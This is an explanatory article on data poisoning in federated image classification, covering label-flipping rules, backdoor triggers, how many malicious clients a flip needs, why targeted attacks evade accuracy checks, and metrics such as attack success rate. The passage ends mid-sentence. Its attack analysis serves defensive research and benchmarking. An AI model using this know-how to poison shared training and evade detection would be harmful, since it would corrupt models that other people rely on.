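# Targeted and untargeted data poisoning in federated image classification on MNIST and CIFAR-10

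## How does federated image classification work, and where can poisoned data enter?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which coordinates the training and merges the results into one shared model. In image classification, the model computes a score for every class on a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest score. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and had phones in mind. A phone holds photographs that its owner may not want to upload, and the owner's behaviour, such as deleting or sharing photos, can supply the labels.

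In data poisoning, a dishonest client trains on false images or labels, and the errors pass into the model that everybody uses. The client can do this because nobody else sees its data. In an untargeted attack, the client tries to make the model worse on every class, while in a targeted attack it tries to cause one chosen mistake, such as classifying dogs as cats, without changing the model's other predictions.

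### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model, which is a long list of parameters $w_t$. It picks a random fraction $C$ of the $K$ clients and sends them $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own $n_k$ images: it takes a small batch, computes which change in the parameters would make the model fit the batch's labels better, takes a small step in that direction, and goes on to the next batch. After $E$ passes over its data (epochs) the client has its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, and returns it. The server takes the average, weighted by the number of images:

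$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

$S_t$ is the set of clients chosen for the round, and $n_{S_t}$ is the total number of images they hold. McMahan and colleagues write the sum over all $K$ clients, although only the chosen ones report. This rule, called federated averaging (FedAvg), is the undefended baseline in poisoning research.

It often helps to think in updates instead of whole models. A client's update is the change it made, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. Since the weights in the average add up to one, the formula above is the same as

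$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, \Delta_k$$

so the new global model is the old one plus the average update. This also clears up a confusion over names. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 poisoning attacks and 17 defences, found that some poisoning papers that say they use FedAvg really use FedOpt, a variant in which the server multiplies the average update by a learning rate of its own. Those papers set that rate to 1, and with a rate of 1 and the same weights the two rules give the same model.

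McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of neural networks works by training two small digit classifiers, each on its own 600 images. The averaged model was bad when the classifiers started from different random parameters, but it fitted the full training set better than either classifier when they started from the same ones. FedAvg therefore relies on every client in a round starting from the same $w_t$.

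Each client's weight in the average depends on how many clients the server picks per round. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, used 50 clients and picked 5 per round with equal weights, so each chosen client contributed a fifth of the average. If 5 of the 50 clients are attackers, a random pick of 5 contains no attacker in about 58% of rounds. In the remaining rounds, at least a fifth of the average comes from clients training on falsified data. Without a defence, poisoned updates therefore enter the model in bursts, separated by stretches of honest training.

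### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Most experiments on this subject use one or both of two public datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in ten classes. The images are greyscale and measure 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images for each.

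On MNIST, researchers usually train a small convolutional network (a CNN, which slides small learned filters across the image). McMahan and colleagues used one with two convolutional layers and about 1.7 million parameters. Another common choice is LeNet-5, a digit-reading network from the 1990s. On CIFAR-10, many recent papers use ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections that make deep networks easier to train. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used LeNet-5 on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Tolpegin and colleagues used a CNN with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, and it reached 78.3% accuracy in federated training without an attack.

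MNIST is much easier to classify than CIFAR-10. With images distributed evenly among clients and a tenth of the clients taking part in each round, McMahan and colleagues reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST in as few as 18 rounds, but on CIFAR-10 they needed 280 rounds for 80% and 2,000 for 85%. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how data affects federated training, attributes the gap mainly to the geometry of the classes. Handwritten sevens look much like each other and little like fours, whereas photographs of dogs vary widely and some resemble cats. The survey's median accuracy is 89.96% for MNIST and 72.42% for CIFAR-10. Those medians pool papers with different networks, numbers of rounds and class mixes (one MNIST entry stops after ten rounds), so they are better evidence that MNIST is easier than of the accuracy achievable on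 either dataset.

A well-trained MNIST model makes few mistakes without an attack, so nearly all the errors that appear under attack come from the attack. A CIFAR-10 model is already wrong fairly often, and it confuses some classes much more than others. In Tolpegin and colleagues' unpoisoned training, the final model classified 200 of the 1,000 test dogs as cats but only 16 of the 1,000 airplanes as birds. An attacker who wants dogs classified as cats would therefore get a fifth of them without poisoning any data. Nguyen and colleagues warn that MNIST results can make a method seem to carry over to harder images better than it does, which is a reason to give more weight to CIFAR-10 results where the two disagree.

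### Turning one dataset into many clients

Neither dataset comes divided among clients, so experimenters split up the training images themselves. The simplest way is to shuffle the images and deal them out evenly, which gives every client roughly the same mix of classes. This is usually called an IID (independent and identically distributed) split. McMahan and colleagues gave 100 clients 600 MNIST images each. Tolpegin and colleagues used 50 clients, so an even split of CIFAR-10 would give each client 1,000 images.

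Real clients aren't like that, since one person photographs dogs and another photographs trucks. McMahan and colleagues imitated this with a crude non-IID split: they sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 blocks of 300 images, and gave each client two blocks, so that most clients saw only two digits. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, made the unevenness adjustable. Their tool was the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of proportions that add up to one. For each of 100 clients they drew such a list $q$ over the ten CIFAR-10 classes,

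$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

and gave the client 500 images in those proportions. Here $p$ is the overall class mix (one tenth for each class) and $\alpha$ is the Dirichlet parameter. A very large $\alpha$ gives every client the same mix; as $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client ends up with a single class. A follow-up, *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020), spells out the dealing step: the images go out without replacement, so no two clients share one.

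Other papers instead make a separate draw for each class to decide what share of its images each client gets, a version Nguyen and colleagues describe. With five clients, the draw might be 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3%. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of dogs, so the second client would get 2,600 of them and the fifth would get 150. Clients can then differ in how many images they hold as well as in their mix of classes.

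Nguyen and colleagues call values up to 0.1 extreme, values between about 0.3 and 1 moderate, and values of 100 or more close to IID. Zhang and colleagues use 0.5. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025), which uses "Byzantine" for clients that may misbehave in any way, divides CIFAR-10 among 16 clients and notes that parameter values below 1 leave a client with only a few dominant classes.

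Papers don't all define $\alpha$ the same way, so the same value can describe different splits. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by the class mix, so with ten equal classes their 0.5 puts 0.05 on each class. A paper that puts 0.5 on each class directly is describing a much less uneven split. Simulated splits vary the class proportions but mostly leave out the few clients with very large collections and the phones that drop out partway through. Nguyen and colleagues think these splits tend to overstate accuracy and stability as a result. The class mix also limits poisoning, since an attacker can't relabel dog images on a client that has none.

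### Why the server cannot check the labels

In centralised training, whoever trains the model has the data and can clean it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists several cleaning methods in its guide to attacks on machine learning, including an early one that removes any training example whose addition lowers the model's accuracy. All of these methods require access to the training examples, which a federated server doesn't have. Each client instead sends the server a list of parameters, perhaps a million or more numbers, none of which corresponds to an image or a label.

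Asking clients to send some of their images for inspection would defeat the purpose of the system. McMahan and colleagues suggest that clients could even send their updates through an anonymising network, since averaging doesn't depend on who sent what. The server then couldn't tell whether two odd updates came from the same client. Most of the defences in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark require the server to see at least the separate updates, which is somewhat more than it needs for averaging.

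An unusual update does not prove that a client's data is poisoned, because an honest client whose photographs are nearly all of trucks will also send one. Nguyen and colleagues say poisoned clients are hard to spot because of this natural variety and the privacy rules.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Tolpegin and colleagues set out a threat model (a statement of who the attacker is and what they control) that suits data poisoning well. The server is honest, but some fraction of the clients, the attacker share, is malicious. The attacker may have added their own devices, broken into other people's, or paid the owners. Each malicious client can change the training data on its own device, but not other clients' data, the training code, the loss function or the server's averaging. The attacker doesn't need to know what kind of network the clients are training, so someone with no expertise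 could carry out the attack. Attackers are normally a minority. Tolpegin and colleagues vary the share from 2% to 50%, with 10% as the default, and Zhang and colleagues test 10%, 20% and 48%.

The simplest attack within these limits is label flipping, which changes the labels but not the images. For example, a malicious client might relabel its dogs as cats. Training reduces the loss $-\log p_y$ for each image, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the labelled class $y$. A training step on a relabelled dog therefore raises the score for "cat" and lowers the score for "dog", whereas the true label would have raised the score for "dog". The client otherwise follows the protocol and returns its model update, which the server averages into the shared model for the next round. Updates from honest clients with correctly labelled dogs counteract this effect.

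The amount of false data can be small. If CIFAR-10 is split evenly among 50 clients and 5 of them are malicious, those 5 hold about 500 dog images. Relabelling these images falsifies 10% of the dog images in the training set but only 1% of the whole set. If the malicious clients mislabelled every image they hold, they would falsify 10% of the training set.

NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs control over part of the training. Federated learning removes some of that difficulty, since it gives every participant such control. The real-world cases NIST documents involve a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, none of them a federated image classifier. The evidence from MNIST and CIFAR-10 comes from simulations in which the experimenters chose which participants would attack.

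### Data poisoning and model poisoning

Data poisoning differs from model poisoning, in which the malicious client alters the training procedure or the update itself. A model poisoner can reverse the sign of its update, replace it with random noise, or multiply it by the number of clients so that averaging doesn't dilute it. A data poisoner can only send the update that normal training on false data produces, so it is weaker, but its updates look more ordinary. Published comparisons often mix the two. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the untargeted attacks are mostly model poisoning, while the targeted ones are data poisoning or hybrids, which falsify the data and also manipulate the training or the update. The benchmark's averages for "data poisoning" include the hybrids. If a defence in such a comparison does better against one goal than the other, the cause may be the goal or the attacker's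 extra powers, and the averages alone can't separate them. A fair comparison of targeted and untargeted data poisoning has to limit both attackers to changing their own training data.

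## What makes an attack targeted or untargeted?

Targeted and untargeted data poisoning attackers can both change only their own training data, but they differ in the mistakes they want the trained model to make.

### The two goals

Write $F_w(x)$ for the class that a model with parameters $w$ predicts for an image $x$, and $y$ for the image's true class. An untargeted attacker chooses false data that will make the error rate over all test images,

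$$\Pr[F_w(x) \neq y],$$

as high as possible. Any wrong answer will do. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, describe the result as an unusable model, and give the example of a company attacking a competitor's system.

A targeted attacker picks a set of inputs $A$ and a wrong label $t$, and wants two things at once:

$$\Pr[F_w(x) = t \mid x \in A] \ \text{high}, \qquad \Pr[F_w(x) = y \mid x \notin A] \ \text{as high as without the attack.}$$

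The set $A$ can be a whole class, a few particular photographs, or every image that carries a certain mark. For attacks that use a mark, Zhang and colleagues combine the attacker's two goals into one objective to maximise, which is the probability of the true label summed over clean images plus the probability of $t$ summed over marked ones. (Their printed formula swaps the two labels, but the surrounding text makes the meaning clear.) A data poisoner can pursue this objective through ordinary training by mixing correctly labelled images with relabelled ones.

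Some papers define the targeted goal more loosely. Tolpegin and colleagues define it as high error on particular classes, without mentioning a specific wrong label, although their attack aims for one. *GShield* (2025), a paper on a defence against label flipping, defines the goal as getting inputs from a source class classified as the target label without significantly reducing overall performance.

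### Ways to change the labels

Random labels are the obvious choice for an attacker who wants general damage. In *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025), the attackers give a random label to each image in a random subset of their data, which makes their updates close to random too. According to the same paper, attackers often also scale up the update, which turns the attack into model poisoning.

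Other papers use a fixed rule, so a true class always gets the same wrong label. The inverse flip changes label $l$ to $L-l-1$, where $L$ is the number of classes and the numbering starts at 0. With ten classes, this swaps 0 with 9, 1 with 8, and so on. The cyclic flip moves every label up by one, and 9 becomes 0. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) and *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) use the cyclic flip. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) instead swaps neighbouring labels, 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9.

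These rules affect all ten classes, and the dataset's arbitrary class numbering determines which classes they mix up. On CIFAR-10, the inverse flip exchanges airplanes with trucks and cats with frogs, while the pairwise swap exchanges airplanes with automobiles and birds with cats. Both exchange deer with dogs.

An attacker who relabels one source class as one target class chooses the pair deliberately. Tolpegin and colleagues picked three CIFAR-10 pairs according to how often an unpoisoned model already confused them. The model often misclassified dogs as cats, misclassified automobiles as trucks in 56 of 1,000 test images, and rarely misclassified airplanes as birds. If the attacker's data is split evenly among the ten classes, relabeling one class falsifies only a tenth of the labels.

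An attacker can also give every image the same label. Zhang and colleagues include a mode of label flipping in which the attacker chooses the new label, and the attacker could choose the same one for every class. If all clients held the same number of images and 40% of clients labeled every image "cat", 46% of training labels would be "cat", although cats make up 10% of the images.

Finally, the attacker can change the images as well as the labels, which is still data poisoning but not label flipping. In BadNets, an early attack of this kind, the attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives those images the target label. The model learns a backdoor, which means it predicts that label whenever the trigger is present and classifies other images normally.

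| Label change | New label for true class $y$ | What CIFAR-10 dogs (class 5) become | True classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | any of the other nine, equally likely | anything else | all ten |
| Inverse | $9-y$ | deer | all ten |
| Cyclic | $(y+1) \bmod 10$ | frogs | all ten |
| Pairwise swap | $y+1$ if $y$ is even, $y-1$ if odd | deer | all ten |
| One source to one target | $b$ if $y=a$, otherwise unchanged | cats, if the attacker picks that pair | one |
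| Every class to one target | $t$ | cats, if $t$ is "cat" | nine |
| Backdoor | $t$ if the image carries the trigger | cats, only with the trigger | none on clean images |

### Where the border blurs

Random flipping is untargeted and relabeling dogs as cats is targeted, but the pairwise swap is harder to categorize. It affects every class, as an untargeted attack should, yet gives each image one specific wrong label. Rahman and colleagues can therefore report an attack success rate (ASR) for it, which is the share of test images that get the label the attacker wanted.

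The terms "targeted" and "untargeted" are confusing because they combine several choices. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker's objective by three separate attributes. The first is whether the attack covers specific inputs or all of them. The second is whether it seeks a specific wrong label or accepts any. The third is whether it violates availability, by making the service worse for its ordinary users, or integrity, by causing errors while the service appears to work normally. The paper defines untargeted attacks as attacks on availability that cover all inputs, and says that any type of attack can seek a specific wrong label or accept any. In these terms, a pairwise swap is an attack on availability that seeks specific wrong labels.

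The formal goals lead to the same answer. When every test image is under attack, no image can count towards both accuracy and ASR, so the two can't add up to more than 100%. A completely successful swap would therefore leave an accuracy of zero, which violates the second half of the targeted goal, whereas a flip of one class lowers accuracy by at most ten percentage points on a test set with ten equal classes. The inverse, cyclic and pairwise flips are best thought of as untargeted attacks with predictable errors. The same applies to flipping every class to one target, which would leave 10% accuracy if it worked completely.

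Papers don't consistently apply the labels this way. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) call the inverse flip a targeted attack, even though they describe its purpose as degrading performance. Shejwalkar and colleagues credit the same flip to Fang and colleagues and discuss it as an untargeted attack. *Cronus* (2019) classifies label flipping by a consistent rule as an attack on availability. In *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022) call label flipping targeted if the attacker exchanges specific labels and untargeted if the attacker shuffles them at random, so a pairwise swap would seem to count as targeted.

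Sources also disagree over backdoors. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues treat "targeted or backdoor attacks" as one category, whereas Tolpegin and colleagues and *GShield* use "targeted" for flipping a source class to a target class. NIST lists targeted and backdoor poisoning separately, and uses "targeted" for attacks that affect a small number of chosen samples instead of a whole class. Two papers that report success against "targeted attacks" may therefore have tested quite different attacks, so the label rule is a better guide to what was tested than the name.

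A backdoor meets the formal definition of a targeted attack, with $A$ as the set of special inputs. Those inputs needn't carry an artificial pattern. Shejwalkar and colleagues also describe semantic backdoors, which respond to something naturally present in the picture, such as stripes behind a car. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition lock that opens for five particular strangers, or for anybody wearing a polka-dot bow. Backdoors are still worth distinguishing from source-class flips within the targeted family, because a model that classifies dogs as cats fails for every user with a dog, while a backdoor with an artificial trigger has no effect until somebody adds the trigger to an image.

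### How many attackers does a flip need?

A simplified case gives a benchmark for the strength of each flip. Suppose the server could pool all the training data, and every client held the same number of images with the same class mix. A share $f$ of the clients relabels every image of class $a$ as $b$. Among the labels on class-$a$ images, a share $1-f$ then reads $a$ and a share $f$ reads $b$. If the network can't tell the attackers' images from honest ones, its average loss on this class is

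$$-(1-f)\log p_a - f\log p_b,$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the probabilities it assigns to the two labels. The loss is smallest at $p_a = 1-f$ and $p_b = f$, so the best the network can do is copy the label shares. It predicts $b$ only if $f$ is greater than 1/2.

Now let the attackers spread their false labels evenly over the nine wrong classes. Each wrong label gets a share of only $f/9$, and the true label stays ahead as long as

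$$1-f > \frac{f}{9}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad f < 0.9.$$

More generally, if the most common wrong label makes up a fraction $q$ of the false labels, the true label remains the most common until $f$ reaches $1/(1+q)$. If the false labels are split evenly between two classes, this threshold is 2/3. An attacker who falsifies half of the class-$a$ images cannot make $b$ more common than $a$, since at most half of the labels could then be $b$.

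With 40% attackers, 60 of every 100 labels on a class are true whether the attackers use fixed or random flips. Fixed flips put the other 40 on a single wrong class, while random flips put only four or five on each wrong class. By this calculation, fixed flips should be much stronger than random ones for the same number of attackers. Even an untargeted attacker should therefore do better by giving each class one consistent wrong label. NIST says that label flipping may need a large percentage of poisoned samples to degrade a whole model, which fits the high thresholds.

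Backdoors escape the calculation. Honest clients have no images with the trigger, so every label on a triggered image is the attacker's, whatever the value of $f$. Nobody supplies the correct label that would outvote it. (Honest clients still pull against the attack indirectly, since they train the model to recognise the rest of the picture.)

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved matching thresholds for a single model trained on noisy labels. They consider losses that add up to a constant $C$ over all $k$ possible labels of an image, such as the mean absolute error. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, uniformly at random, the expected loss on the noisy data is

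$$R^{\eta} = \frac{C\eta}{k-1} + \left(1 - \frac{\eta k}{k-1}\right) R,$$

where $R$ is the expected loss on the true labels. While $\eta$ is below $(k-1)/k$, the factor in front of $R$ is positive, so the same model minimises both losses. For ten classes that limit is 0.9. For noise that depends on the class, their theorem requires the true label to be more common than each wrong one, which for a fixed flip means $\eta < 1/2$.

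Clients in federated learning normally train with the loss $-\log p_y$. These theorems don't directly cover that loss because its sum over all possible labels isn't constant. The label-share argument applies to it, provided the network can output the right probabilities and doesn't memorise individual false labels.

### Images near the boundary

The threshold of 1/2 assumes that the network can tell for certain that an image belongs to $a$ or $b$. Often it can't, especially on CIFAR-10. Take an image that the network can only narrow down to $a$ with probability $p$ and $b$ with probability $1-p$. If attackers relabel $a$ as $b$ and leave $b$ alone, the share of $a$ labels on such images falls to $p(1-f)$, and $b$ wins whenever

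$$p(1-f) < \frac{1}{2}.$$

With 10% attackers, this happens for $p$ below about 0.56, and with 40% attackers, for $p$ below 0.83. A one-way flip of dogs to cats should therefore cause the model to classify the most cat-like dogs as cats long before the attackers are a majority. A two-way swap doesn't move the boundary in the pooled case, because the false labels in the two directions balance and $a$ remains the more likely label whenever $p$ is above 1/2 (for $f$ below 1/2). Uniformly random labels don't move the boundary either.

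This may be why the theorem for class-dependent noise also requires that some model have zero expected loss on the clean data. Ghosh and colleagues call this condition restrictive, although symmetric losses also did well in their experiments where it might not hold.

### Why federated training departs from the benchmark

Federated experiments contradict the expectation from pooled data that an honest majority should protect all but the ambiguous images. Tolpegin and colleagues found that when 40% of clients relabelled dogs as cats, the final CIFAR-10 model recognised no dogs. Rahman and colleagues had 40% of clients apply the pairwise swap to evenly divided MNIST data, and undefended averaging ended at 49.6% accuracy. Ambiguity might explain part of the CIFAR-10 result, but hardly the MNIST one, because clean models make very few mistakes on MNIST.

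The calculation wrongly assumes, among other things, that true and false labels are mixed in the same training run. If every client took a single gradient step on all its data per round, the average update would equal a step on the pooled data, and the label shares would have the calculated effect. Rahman and colleagues' clients each trained for three epochs, which is about 30 steps for a client with 600 images in batches of 64. During those steps, an attacker's copy of the model sees only false labels and an honest client's copy sees only true ones. An honest client also has little left to learn from images that the global model already classifies confidently, whereas an attacker's loss on the same kind of image is large. The opposing effects of true and false labels balance at $p_b = f$ in pooled training, but they do not necessarily do so after many separate steps.

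The server then averages parameters, not labels or predictions. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging six honest models with four poisoned ones isn't equivalent to a six-to-four vote, and the averaged network can behave in ways that none of the ten models does.

The random choice of clients also matters, because attackers who are a minority overall can be a majority in a particular round. In Tolpegin and colleagues' setting, with 20 attackers among 50 clients and 5 picked per round, attackers outnumber honest clients in about 31% of rounds. With 5 attackers, this happens in about one round in 200, and their whole training run lasts 200 rounds. Shrestha and Joshi point out the same variation in their experiment, where 10 of 50 clients are attackers and the server picks 10. Attackers make up at least half of the selection in roughly 2 of the 100 rounds.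 Yet across five repetitions, the final MNIST accuracy of undefended averaging had a mean of 72.8% and a standard deviation of 32.8 points. Two such rounds seem too few to explain that spread alone. Their clients also held uneven class mixes, so attackers could dominate a single class without dominating the round.

Kritharakis and colleagues cite an analysis in which Allouah found that client sampling and local training can both amplify the effect of malicious clients. Sampling can't explain Rahman and colleagues' MNIST result, because all of their clients took part in every round, so local training and parameter averaging are the likelier causes. The pooled thresholds are useful for ranking the flips by strength, but not as a safe limit on the number of attackers.

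### Why spare the other classes?

A targeted attack does less damage than an untargeted one could, but its main advantage is that it is harder to detect. NIST says standard performance measures usually reveal availability attacks because the degradation is large. An attack on one class out of ten barely changes those measures. When Tolpegin and colleagues' model stopped recognizing any dogs, its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Misclassifying every dog should alone have lowered accuracy by about 7 points, so the other classes must have added back about 3 points between them. Much of that gain probably came from cats, which the model was now less likely to mislabel as dogs. A backdoor can be even harder to detect, because accuracy on each class can stay the same as long as the test images don't contain the trigger.

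A targeted attacker also needs the model to work well enough that people use it. If it fails on most inputs, they will replace it and the attack will have no effect. Flipping the labels of only one of the ten classes also makes the attacker's update look more like an honest one, since nine tenths of the attacker's data still pulls the model in the same direction as honest data. The update still carries traces of the flip, mainly in the parameters that produce the scores of the two classes involved.

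Shejwalkar and colleagues dispute the idea that untargeted attacks are easy to notice. They give the example of a classifier of handwritten characters whose accuracy would be 85% without an attack and is between 78% and 82% with one. A company that has never seen the 85% may assume the lower figure is the best available. This is a fair objection to NIST's rule, which applies to large drops. But an untargeted attacker who stays hidden this way can have only a small effect. If 4 points is the largest loss that would go unnoticed, spreading it evenly means 4 more misclassified images per hundred in each class, whereas the attackers in Tolpegin and colleagues' study got every dog misclassified for about the same overall loss.

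## How is the success of each attack measured?

The same drop in overall accuracy can mean that the model is slightly worse on every class or that it no longer works for one class. Experimenters therefore report accuracy together with at least one score that covers only the images under attack.

### Accuracy, source recall and attack success rate

Top-1 accuracy is the share of clean test images for which the model's highest-scoring class is the true one. If $D$ is the test set,

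$$\text{Acc} = \frac{|\{x \in D : F_w(x) = y\}|}{|D|}.$$

Source recall is the same count restricted to $D_a$, the test images of the source class $a$:

$$R_a = \frac{|\{x \in D_a : F_w(x) = a\}|}{|D_a|}.$$

Some papers call this source class accuracy, among them *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022), which tests flips of sevens to ones on MNIST and dogs to cats on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate (ASR) for a flip from $a$ to $b$ is the share of source images that get the attacker's label:

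$$\text{ASR}_{a \to b} = \frac{|\{x \in D_a : F_w(x) = b\}|}{|D_a|}.$$

Source recall, attack success rate (ASR) and the share of source images given some third label add up to one. A fall in recall therefore doesn't show whether the model gave the misclassified images the target label or another one. Tolpegin and colleagues score their attacks by recall, so their finding that the model recognised no dogs doesn't by itself establish that it classified them all as cats.

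Two attacks can lower overall accuracy by the same amount but affect individual classes differently. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 800 of the 1,000 test images in each class and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong labels. Attack A lowers the number of correctly classified images to 750 in every class. Attack B makes the model label 500 of the correctly classified dogs as cats and leaves the other classes unchanged. Attack A leaves $10 \times 750$ correctly classified images and attack B leaves $9 \times 800 + 300$. Both totals are 7,500, so accuracy falls from 80% to 75% in each case.

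| | No attack | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| Recall of dogs | 80% | 75% | 30% |
| Dog-to-cat ASR | 2.2% | 2.8% | 52.2% |

When a test set has $K$ classes of equal size, accuracy is the average of the class recalls:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k.$$

With ten classes, a change in one class's recall changes accuracy by a tenth as much, though this is only approximate for MNIST because its test classes differ a little in size. For example, in *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained classifier of hand-drawn sketches across ten clients. When all ten clients relabelled circles as donuts, the ASR was 97.80%, compared with 0.60% without an attack. A tenth of that difference is 9.72 points, and accuracy fell by 9.70 points.

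Overall accuracy can understate the damage even more when recall rises in the target class. With 10% of clients relabelling dogs as cats, Tolpegin and colleagues measured a 6.12-point loss in recall for dogs and a 3.00-point gain for cats. Together, these changes lower overall accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, call targeted attacks much weaker than untargeted ones because they affect only a subset of inputs. This must be true when attacks are measured by overall accuracy. A flip that reduced dog recall to zero would lower the invented model's accuracy by 8 points, and in a test with a hundred equal classes it could lower accuracy by at most one point. But for a client who photographs only dogs, attack B would lower accuracy from 80% to 30%.

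### Which images count towards ASR?

*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) gives a general formula that measures a backdoor's success as the share of a set $X^*$ of backdoor images that the model assigns to the target class. Papers differ in which images they include in $X^*$ and, for label flips, in which label counts as a success.

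| Attack | Test images counted | Label that counts as success | ASR of the invented model without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source class to one target | 1,000 source images | the target | 2.2% |
| Fixed flip of every class | all 10,000 | each image's own flipped label | 2.2% |
| Backdoor, target class left out | 9,000 with the trigger added | the target | 2.2% |
| Backdoor, target class included | 10,000 with the trigger added | the target | 10% |

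(The two backdoor rows assume that the trigger has no effect on a model that never trained on it.)

The first version is the usual one for source-class flips. Perifanis and Pavlidis, for example, count how many of 500 clean circles the model classifies as donuts. Rahman and colleagues use the second version for their pairwise swap. On evenly divided MNIST data without a defence, the model's accuracy was 49.6% and the ASR was 49.2%. These add up to almost 100%, so nearly every error was the one the attackers wanted. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 42.1% and the ASR was 36.4%, so about a fifth of the images received neither the correct label nor the attackers' target label.

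The first two versions can give very different numbers for the same model. Suppose a researcher scores attack B over all 10,000 test images, with "cat" as the wanted label for dogs and some fixed wrong label for each other class. The ASR is then 7.2%, the average of 52.2% for dogs and 2.2% for each of the other nine classes. An ASR of 7% can therefore mean either that an attack on every class nearly failed or that an attack on one class worked on about half its images.

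Images that already belong to the target class complicate the measurement of backdoor attacks. If the target is "cat" and the model classifies a triggered photograph of a cat as a cat, it is correct, so the result shouldn't count as a success for the attacker. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025), which tests its attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, excludes such images, as do Perifanis and Pavlidis. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) defines attack success rate (ASR) as the fraction of triggered test inputs that the model misclassifies as the target. Read literally, this definition includes triggered cats in the denominator but never in the numerator, which would cap the ASR at 90% on a balanced ten-class test.

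Including images of the target class raises the ASR most when it is low. It would raise the ASR from 50% to about 53% for a backdoor that works on half of the other images, but from 2% to 10% for a model with no backdoor. Zhang and colleagues divide by the number of poisoned test samples, a definition that does not specify whether these include images of the target class. If they do, correct classifications of those images could account for most of the ASRs of about 9% that the best defences averaged on CIFAR-10.

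A server can't normally compute the ASR of a backdoor because, as *BaFFLe* (2020), a paper on a backdoor defence, points out, only the attacker knows which inputs trigger it. A server with labelled test images could notice attack B from the recall of dogs, but it might not notice a backdoor. ASR is therefore a measure for experiments, where the researchers control both the attacker and the server.

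### The background rate

Even without an attack, a model makes some of the mistakes an attacker wants. Perifanis and Pavlidis measured this background rate by running the same 50 rounds of training with no malicious clients. The model classified 3 of the 500 circles as donuts, a rate of 0.60%, and it classified 0.42% of the triggered images from other classes as donuts. With one malicious client among the ten, the flip's ASR was also 0.60%, so the flip had no measurable effect even though its ASR wasn't zero. The backdoor raised the rate for triggered images from 0.42% to 0.73%, or from about 19 to about 33 of the 4,500 images.

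The background rate is higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Rahman and colleagues' defence excluded every attacker in their main CIFAR-10 experiment, but the ASR still ended at 3.2%. This is about what ordinary mistakes would produce, since accuracy was 72.0% and spreading the remaining 28% evenly over the nine wrong labels would give each 3.1%. On MNIST, the same defence left an ASR of 0.1%.

Averages over all classes hide the pairs that a model confuses most. Tolpegin and colleagues' unpoisoned model already confused dogs with cats 20% of the time, so a raw ASR of 25% would be a small effect for that pair but a large one for airplanes and birds. The simplest correction is to subtract the same pair's background rate, measured in an otherwise identical run without attackers. If the invented model had labelled all 200 of its misclassified dogs as cats, attack B would have raised the ASR from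 20% to 70%, a difference of 50 points, the same as with evenly spread errors.

Subtraction doesn't help when a model has stopped working. A model that classifies every image as a cat has a dog-to-cat ASR of 100% and an accuracy of 10%, whether or not an attack was aimed at that result. A broken model can also have a low ASR. When Rahman and colleagues tried a cruder version of their defence on CIFAR-10 with very uneven class mixes, its ASR was 15.8%, compared with 18.7% for undefended averaging, but its accuracy was 13.0%, compared with 43.8%. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), an evaluation of backdoor defences for detecting network intrusions, also found that undefended averaging had a low ASR on one dataset because the classifier was weak, not because it resisted the attack.

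### Adding accuracy and ASR together

Because neither number is enough, Zhang and colleagues combine them. They score a targeted attack by its targeted attack impact (TAI),

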